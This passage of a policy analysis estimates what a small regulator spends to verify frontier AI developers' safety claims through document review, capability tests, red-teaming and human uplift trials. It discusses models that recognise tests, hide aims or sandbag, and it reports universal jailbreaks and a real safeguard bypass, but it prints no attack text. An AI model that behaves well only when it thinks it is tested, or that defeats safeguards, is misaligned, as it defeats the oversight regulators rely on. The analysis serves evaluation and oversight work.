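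Until then, models are probably safest to use in the first two steps, where they can flag a missing item or a contradiction and a person can check it in minutes. Even in those steps, a report of no problems is weak evidence if nobody knows how often the model misses them. A regulator would also have to decide whether to use a developer's model to review that developer's own safety case.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

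The requests that the AI Office sent on 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which include testing their models, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure.

Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, disclosed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a compliance firm's summary of that story, has the fullest list of the safety questions. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure that houses them, and how they would stop a person or another AI system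 from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. This figure probably overstates the scale of the safety inquiry. Nemko Digital attributes it to a separate set of requests about copyright, while the safety questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name those developers.

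The requests have so far revealed more to outsiders about the office's priorities than about any company's conduct. Most of the reported safety questions concern processes and safeguards, which companies can answer from existing records. The question about evaluators' recommendations looks especially useful for the time it takes, because broken promises are among the easiest things to find in documents if someone has kept a list of what was promised. In its May review, for instance, METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people and offer finer answer options. A reviewer with that list and the next survey could determine in an hour or two whether the company had followed the advice.

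Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a less authoritative source, similarly describes the copyright requests as aimed especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content. It makes sense for a small office to write first to the companies it knows least about, but there is a risk that a company can avoid formal questions by handling the informal talks well.

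According to the European Commission's page on Article 91, a formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. A misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine, but an evasive answer in an informal conversation can't.

Christoph's question, whether the office would send requests routinely or wait for trouble, is still open. The office acted within three weeks of gaining its powers, but this was shortly after several widely reported hacking incidents involving AI models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply. Reading 30 replies at only five person-days each would also take 150 person-days, more than two thirds of the staff time the reference regulator has for an entire release.

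### Invented and selected evidence

Reviewers may catch a forged test log if its figures are inconsistent, but they will usually miss a careful forgery, which reads just like a genuine log. The threat of a fine makes forgery riskier for the company but doesn't help reviewers detect it.

Selection is probably the more common problem, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a test, and that the company tries ten versions. If the results are independent, the chance that the model passes at least one of them is

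1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A company can run several versions of a test and report only one with a reassuring result. The report may describe that version accurately, and the reader sees a well-designed test. The reviewer can ask for a list of every test the company ran, including the ones it abandoned. This helps because omitting a test would make the list a false statement, but the reviewer still cannot tell from the list alone whether it is complete.

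The blogger thezvi argues similarly in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report is reassuring only if Anthropic has not silently left out the worst. The company did disclose some awkward facts. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once let unmonitored, unrestricted agents have access to sensitive resources. These admissions are some evidence of candour, because a company determined to look good would have kept such facts to itself, but they cannot show that there was nothing else to admit.

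Reviewers are equally unable to catch a problem that the company itself doesn't know about. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. It then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Nobody could have found the gap by reading the company's earlier reports, because the people who wrote them did not know about it. Someone who tried to get a forbidden request past the filters might have found it.

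## Running tests on the model

Testing can reveal problems that a developer left out of its documents or never noticed. The regulator, or an evaluator working for it, gives the model a set of tasks and records what it does. The most common type is a capability test, which checks a claim such as "this model cannot break into a company network without expert help". Skilled human attackers may find weaknesses that a fixed set of tasks misses, but a regulator can run the same tasks on all 24 releases in a year and compare the results.

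The model may fail at a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester wrote a bad task, supplied poor tools or stopped too soon. Most of the cost of a good capability test comes from ruling out these other explanations.

### From access to result

The tester first arranges access, ideally to a version with most of the guardrails removed. Setting up accounts, security and test software probably takes two or three days once the developer has agreed.

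Public benchmarks are free to download, but a developer may have trained its model on them, so a regulator also needs private tasks. Software can write simple tasks cheaply. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can keep track of what others know, cost about $9.70 per usable task to build, although its automated pipeline needed about thirteen attempts for each one.

Long, realistic tasks are harder to make. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended a set of 46 hand-made computer tasks to 77. For most of the new tasks, the team ran a working scientific or engineering program under many settings and gave the agent six examples of its behavior. The agent then had to write a program that reproduced those examples and three hidden ones. The team checked that a reference solution earned full marks, that the starting files left real work to do and that the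 instructions matched what the grader rewarded. But larger trials of the original tasks had turned up faults in both the tasks and the grading. Regulators should worry about such faults because they could mistake models' failures on an unsolvable task for evidence of safety.

Tasks about viruses or network intrusion also need a specialist to write and check them. If each takes three person-days, which is a guess, 40 tasks take 120 person-days, more than half of the reference regulator's allowance for a release. The regulator can avoid repeating this work by using the same tasks on every release, but it then has to keep them secret. That may require tamper-resistant hardware, or at least that the developer switch off its logs.

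The tester also has to draw out the model's best performance, known as elicitation, by giving it good instructions, suitable software tools and enough time to work. Time has become the expensive part. Models read and write text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and testers usually cap how many a model may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens on its cyber tasks, measuring each task's length by the time a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the higher cap raised the length of the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

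AISI explained in May that it set a low token cap because, without it, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate the measure. A low cap is reasonable for tracking progress, but a regulator that wants to know whether a model "cannot" do something should use a much higher one, because a well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens. Extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, as in coding and hacking, so a tester should try several budgets and see whether the score is still rising.

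### What the runs cost

The price of a single attempt varies by a factor of about 20,000. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm. A 400-token answer costs $0.02, excluding the question and any reasoning the model writes first. An agent costs far more because it sends the growing record of its work back to the model at each step.

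The table combines that calculation with costs per task from Artificial Analysis, The Decoder, a technology news site, and Li and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One short chat answer | GPT-6 Astra | $0.02 |
| Average task in a mixed index | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.18 |
| Average task in a mixed index | GPT-6 Astra | $3.26 |
| Average task in a mixed index | Claude Fable 5.1 | $7.63 |
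| Office work with many files | Claude Opus 5 | $17.79 |
| Office work with many files | Claude Fable 5 | $22.30 |
| Computer task of up to three hours | Average of 15 models | $48.41 |
| Computer task of up to three hours | GPT-6 Astra | $397.16 |

A careful buyer would probably pay less than the last two prices. Li and colleagues used list prices, but OpenAI charges 90% less for text that it has recently processed and stored. GPT-6 Astra used 39 million tokens per task, nearly all of them repeats of its earlier work. If nine tenths of the tokens qualified for the discount, the cost would fall from $397 to about $85.

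The cost of running a whole benchmark also varies widely. One pass over a set of software tasks costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). A full run of Artificial Analysis's index on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, according to The Decoder. Running GPT-6 Astra on Li and colleagues' 77 tasks cost about $30,600. If the agent has to train models of its own, the tester also pays for graphics processors. In *ResearchGym* (2026), where agents attempt real AI research, the processors cost about $360, in addition to more than $300 for the model.

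The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) ran nine models through nine benchmarks for about $40,000, less than $2 for each of its 21,730 attempts. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) notes that this paid for only one run of each combination. Eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. On one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. A regulator testing a dangerous task has the opposite concern, that a model that fails once might succeed on the next try.

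Failed attempts also cost more than successful ones. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on the long tasks it solved and $664 on those it didn't, because failed runs go on longer and each later step sends the model a longer record of the run. A regulator checking a claim that a model lacks a capability relies on failed runs as evidence, so the check costs the most when the claim is true.

Testers can save money by running only some of the tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that running a fifth of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, costs $41 to $80, compared with about $225 for the full set. It also found that estimating a success rate and finding failures call for different subsets of tasks. A regulator looking for a rare dangerous success has a similar problem, because a subset that reproduces the average score can easily leave out the one hard task a new model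 has learned to do.

### Grading and comparing with people

Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer. The grade should not rely on the agent's own account, because in Li and colleagues' runs, 92% of the agents' claims to have finished came in runs that never passed. Open-ended work costs more to grade. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. Each attempt costs about $400 to run, and grading it costs another $66 with a small model as judge or about $830 with a stronger one. Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts to look for cheating and broken tools. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports environmental errors in about 40% of runs on two benchmarks.

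A score is easier to interpret if the regulator knows how people would do on the same tasks. METR notes that comparing what agents and people spend requires a common unit, such as dollars. Testing people is expensive. METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, included 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours. If every attempt had used the full time and the experts had charged $150 an hour (an assumed rate), the attempts would have cost about $85,000. The regulator can reuse the human results, like the tasks themselves, for many models.

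The next table shows the estimated cost for the reference regulator of testing for one danger, such as cyberattacks. The estimate assumes 40 private tasks shared by all 24 releases, 40 practice runs and three scored attempts at each task, at $85 to $397 a run. It also assumes that one expert spends eight hours attempting each task. The person-days are rough judgements.

| Step | Person-days per release | Money per release |
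|---|---|---|
| Arrange access and set up | 3 | – |
| Build the tasks | 5 | – |
| Draw out the best performance | 15 | $3,400–$15,900 |
| Run the tasks | 2 | $10,200–$47,700 |
| Grade and read transcripts | 10 | Small |
| Compare with people | – | $2,000 |
| Write up the findings | 5 | – |
| Total | 40 | $15,600–$65,600 |

An equal split of the regulator's budget gives each kind of claim 44 person-days and about $42,000 per release. That is enough time to test for one danger, but enough money only if the tester gets most of the discount. The Californian and European rules both cover at least three dangers.

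Across 24 releases, the work would take 960 person-days, or 18% of the total, but nearly all of it is technical. Together with document review, it would use about three quarters of the regulator's 1,900 technical staff days a year. If the tasks leaked or became too easy after three months, the regulator would have to build four sets a year, which would add 15 person-days per release.

### How many trials are enough

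In a capability test, the tester looks for a single success. Other claims are about how often something happens, such as "the model gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 10,000 conversations". For these, the tester needs to know how many trials without a failure would support the claim.

Suppose that the model fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p for which

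(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, a tester can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To conclude that it is probably below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. These cost $600 at $0.02 each, but $600,000 at $20 each, roughly the price of each office task. The larger sum is 12% of the reference regulator's annual budget for computing and contractors. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

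With $42,000, the regulator can buy 2.1 million chat answers, 2,100 office tasks or about 105 of the long computer tasks at list price. If none fails, the upper bounds on the failure rate are 1 in 700,000, 1 in 700 and 1 in 35, respectively. The regulator can therefore check claims about rare failures fairly well for chatbots but very poorly for agents. Failures by agents are also likely to do more damage, because agents act on what they write.

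Finding no failures in too few trials gives false assurance. If a model fails once in every 10,000 uses on average, a test of 1,000 trials will find no failures about 90% of the time. A company could honestly report that result even though the model, at a million uses a day, would fail about 100 times a day.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a tester runs 300 prompts 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, the 30,000 trials may provide little more information than 300 would. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, so the bound is almost useless for predicting how well a model will withstand them.

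### The Verification Tax

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a related result about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time. Wang considers how to estimate the average gap between confidence and accuracy from m test questions with known answers, when the model gets a fraction ε of questions wrong.

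When the gap is about as large as the error rate, there is a threshold near

m · ε ≈ 1.

The product m · ε is the number of errors the tester should expect. When it is well below 1, the sample will probably contain no errors, and no method can tell a well-calibrated model from a poorly calibrated one. If a model is wrong once in 10,000 questions, a test needs roughly 10,000 questions to detect the difference at all. With exactly 10,000, the tester still has a 37% chance of seeing no errors. The 3/n rule is stricter because it requires three expected errors, which lowers that chance to 5%.

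Measuring the gap accurately is harder than detecting it. The best achievable error is proportional to (Lε/m)^(1/3), where m is the number of questions and L describes how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes, so halving the error takes eight times as many questions. If the tester can choose which confidence levels to examine, the error is proportional to √(ε/m). It then no longer depends on L, and halving it takes only four times as many questions.

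Wang also proves that no model can establish its own calibration, or another model's, unless someone supplies the right answers. This is a useful warning to a regulator that plans to use one model to grade another.

Wang's summary, "better models are harder to audit", is broader than what the mathematics shows. The theorems concern one measure of calibration and assume that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence. They don't show that harm in general becomes undetectable as models improve. A tester who wants to know whether a model can design a pathogen can choose the hardest relevant questions instead of waiting for a random error.

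### Trading access for data and computing

A tester might try to make up for a small budget with deeper access to the model, or for poor access with more queries. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured these trade-offs on three audit tasks with known answers. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's depth of access to the model, number of queries and number of parameters, and ran each combination 64 times.

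In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, and an auditor with enough of them doesn't need to see anything else.

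Access mattered most in the manipulation task. The probe had to detect whether a developer had reported a classifier's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task and scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random manipulated answer above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

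When the probe was given only the final prediction, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The classifier's last internal layer added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but only when the probe had something to compare the answer with.

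The lie-detection task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Given a question and a reply, the probe predicted whether the reply was a lie that the model had been told to tell. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Thirty times as much data therefore nearly made up for the missing layer, and did so completely on one of the models, Mistral.

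This could help a regulator negotiate access to a model's internals. At $0.02 each, 3,000 chat replies cost $60, whereas access to internals may take months of argument about trade secrets. If a single layer gives most of the benefit, the regulator can ask for only that layer, and the developer has less to object to. The manipulation task suggests that a regulator that doubts the developer's honesty should be more cautious about relying on one layer, because many layers are harder to fake.

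The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data generally made this slightly worse. The probes had probably learned partly to recognise a model that had been told to lie, which is not much use for detecting lies a model tells without being instructed to.

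The probes were also small, with at most 200,000 parameters in the fairness task and 30,000 in the lie-detection task. Better methods might get more out of the same access, so the scores are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve. Compute in these experiments means the size of the probe, but a regulator spends most of its computing budget running the model under test. The results therefore don't show whether a regulator without access could compensate by paying for longer agent runs.

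### Why good behaviour proves little about disposition

More trials may not help a regulator verify disposition claims, such as the claim that a model will not deceive its developer. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides an aim during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it. If so, true and false claims pass equally often, and a pass should not make the regulator more confident, even after 30,000 trials.

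They accept that behavioural tests can put limits on bias and show that a capability is present, but they don't think such tests can show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. The same difficulty can affect claims that a model lacks a capability, because the model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let evaluators gather internal evidence using linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Linear probes are simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's activations. Activation patching swaps internal values between runs to find which of them change the behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. The drop in Goyal and colleagues' results suggests that such accuracy may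 not hold for a new kind of deception, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive on their own.

Their argument is strongest if models recognise tests and behave differently when they do. There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes on activations could also separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

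Neither result shows that a model would think about the question unprompted or act on the answer, and the evidence is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models controlling robots, the models' written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of dangerous single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a test the model always recognised would understate its unsafe behaviour by more than a third. But the suspicious episodes may differ in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that the scene was probably a test and that refusing might be the right answer, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

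Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing the same to open reasoning models had at most small effects on their answers. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no mention of testing is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

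The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that it is difficult for a model to hide its misbehavior from every test. A model that sometimes mistakes a test for real use will sometimes misbehave in a test. It can reduce that risk by misbehaving only when there are strong signs that it isn't being tested, but then it will also behave well in much of its real use.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Assume that the model misbehaves only when its suspicion is low, and that its suspicion follows bell curves of equal width in tests and in real use. Assume also that it distinguishes the two with an AUROC of 0.89, the best score in Li and colleagues' study of test recognition. If it misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about 1 in 780 tests. By the 3/n rule, about 2,300 trials would probably catch it, which would cost $47,000 at $20 per trial. At an AUROC of 0.76, about 265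 trials would be enough, at a cost of $5,300. But if the model with the 0.89 score misbehaves in only 1% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about 1 in 41,000 tests, and catching it would cost about $2.5 million. These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curves' tails, so only their orders of magnitude are informative.

Testing can probably limit common misbehaviour in models that don't always recognise tests. The cost of catching misbehaviour rises steeply as it gets rarer, and newer models seem to be getting better at telling tests from real use. Testers can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and asking the model to write a new one. They can also alter the model itself. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with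 real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which the European Commission can demand.

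## Expert red-teaming and human trials

A fixed set of tests contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. A person who wants to misuse a model will try something, work out why it failed and try something else. Red-teaming means paying skilled people to do the same, and it is probably the best check available for claims about safeguards. By contrast, one automated test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses prompts designed to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. Astra refused most of them, which is useful evidence only about old attacks.

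Red-teamers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. Narrower jailbreaks are less useful to attackers. In its system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reasoned that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so finding a new jailbreak for each one would soon take an attacker too much effort.

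### How an exercise runs

The regulator and the testers first agree on which danger to test for and what counts as a success. When Britain's AISI tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the list of malicious cyber requests. The testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A regulator should add its own requests, because a developer has probably defended its model best against the requests it thought of.

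For a test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. The four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra had grey-box access, which let them see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. Ordinary attackers have no such access, so a jailbreak that testers found in six hours might take them much longer. The access is still worthwhile for a small regulator, because it costs little and saves expensive expert hours.

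A red team needs people who know how to break AI systems and specialists in the dangerous subject. A model that complies with a request may still give a wrong or useless answer, and only a specialist can tell. When SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra, one answer earned full marks on a hazardous biology task for the first time. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with efficiency and reliability, so it was unclear whether the answer would work in practice.

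The testers also need a time limit and a severity scale. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores, so the same finding can become less severe as other models gain similar capabilities.

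OpenAI instead grades a jailbreak by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks, and then by how much it damages the model's performance. A regulator cannot easily compare results from the two companies, so it would do better to set one scale for all companies.

The last step is a retest. OpenAI reproduces each jailbreak that testers report, applies a fix and tests again. A useful retest includes time for new attempts, because repeating only the old attack confirms very little. According to a summary by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of GPT-5.6's pre-launch testing, some within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones after OpenAI had fixed those.

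### Scarce testers

Companies and institutes seldom publish how large a red team was, how many days it worked or what it cost. The largest public figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams spent "thousands of hours in total" attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Even 2,000 hours would be 250 person-days, more than the 220 the reference regulator has for all its work on one release.

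Few people have all the skills this work requires, and some of it also requires a security clearance. OpenAI has shown its scenarios for novel biological threats only to selected outsiders. Classified knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is presumably even harder to share with a contractor. Cyber testers are probably the easiest to hire, because companies already pay people to attack their networks, but the best are expensive.

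Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and nuclear plants, to work out who should do which checks on AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive grey-box and white-box tests, and leave most black-box tests to private firms under public oversight. They suggest that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this, so a body of 40 people would find the recommendation hard to follow. The recommendation is plausible but unproven, because they studied how existing regimes divide the work and did not measure how well each division performs.

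The regulator has another reason to commission at least some exercises itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

### How long it takes to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public data on expert red-teaming. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. The table adds later results from several sources.

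| System | Type of misuse | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Newest ChatGPT model, May 2026 | Cyber | About 6 hours | Testers obtained hacking tips |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Some within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
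| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber and others | Thousands of hours, all testers | No universal jailbreak |

The ChatGPT figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, and probably refers to GPT-5.5.

The first two rows are the source of a much-quoted claim that safeguards became 40 times harder to break in six months. They compare two systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so they don't describe the whole industry. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of AISI's red team, contrasts the 5 hours needed to break safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

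A regulator cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found almost no correlation (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort seems to matter much more. A regulator therefore has to test each system, and ideally each type of misuse, separately.

### Why better safeguards make the next check dearer

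A red-teaming exercise can end as soon as the testers break in. If the safeguards hold, the testers use all their time, and the regulator must decide how much time is enough.

Suppose that a team has the same chance of success in every hour and needs T hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The chance that it finds nothing in t hours is

e^(−t/T).

If T is 7 hours, a 20-hour exercise will miss the jailbreak about 6% of the time. If the developer makes its safeguards 40 times stronger, T becomes 280 hours, and the same exercise will find nothing 93% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding the jailbreak, the team needs about three times T, for the same reason that testing for a rare failure takes 3/p trials. That is 21 hours for the weaker safeguards and 840 hours, or 105 person-days, for the stronger ones. Another 40-fold improvement would raise the time needed to 4,200 person-days,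 about 80% of the reference regulator's casework time for the year.

Real testers learn as they go and sometimes run out of ideas, so their chance of success isn't constant, but exercises will probably still have to get longer. The regulator's old exercise will keep returning clean results after it has become too short to catch anything, and nobody will be able to tell from the results alone.

Automated attacks can replace some of the human hours, but they are expensive. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on the A100, an older chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, more than a quarter of the reference regulator's annual budget for computing and contractors. One measured part of the search on Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. A regulator can't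 match these searches, but it can ask for their logs and use its own hours to test what they left out.

### When the testers find nothing

The four private firms found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI describes the firms' access but not the hours they spent, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards would resist a month of expert work or only an afternoon. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. These may have fallen short of the criteria the firms used, and OpenAI put mitigations in place, but they are still a reason not to conclude from the firms' result that no jailbreaks exist.

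The wording of a clean result also determines what it rules out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top of Anthropic's five-step scale, so the statement would be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks one step below.

A clean result can quickly become contentious, as it did with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.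 According to Anthropic, the American testing centre, then called CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The thousands of hours of testing before launch were probably not wasted, because the testers were looking for a universal jailbreak and the Amazon researchers found a narrow one. If 2,000 hours of independent attempts produced no universal jailbreak, the constant-chance model implies that finding one would take more than about 670 hours on average. But the teams may well have tried many of the same things, which would make the evidence weaker.

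A regulator should therefore ask for a record of each tester's hours, experience and access, the types of attack they tried and the severity level they were looking for. It can check the team's skill by giving them an older model with a known weakness, without telling them what the weakness is. If the team misses it, finding nothing in the new model probably shouldn't count for much. The extra test might take a few days, and it lets the regulator compare results. For example, the team might break the older model in six hours and fail to break the new one in 300.

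### Trials with novices

Red-teamers can show that a model will give out dangerous information, but not whether an ordinary person could use it. To find that out, researchers run randomised trials. They randomly assign people to a group with the model or a group without it, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants were recruited around Boston and had little laboratory experience; most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. One group had only the ordinary internet, while the other also had the best models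 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were turned off so that the trial tested capability rather than safeguards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and generally got further through the procedures. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

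This result is only weakly reassuring, because so few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a model that doubled them would have passed 64% of the time. A harmless model would have passed about 95% of the time. A regulator who was 70% confident that the models gave no such help should therefore become only about 78% confident after seeing the result. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 650 people.

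AISI's evidence is more worrying. In one of its studies, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI models as for those with only the internet. AISI also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Heavier users might have been more motivated, though, and Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells. The protocol result and the Boston result are compatible, because writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out by hand.

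The cost of the Boston trial has to be estimated. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in all. At $25 an hour, their pay would come to about $570,000. If ten staff worked on the trial for six months at $250,000 a year each, and the laboratory and materials cost $500,000, the total would be about $2.3 million. That is nearly half of the reference regulator's budget for computing and contractors. With 650 participants, participant pay alone would come to $2.4 million at the same rate.

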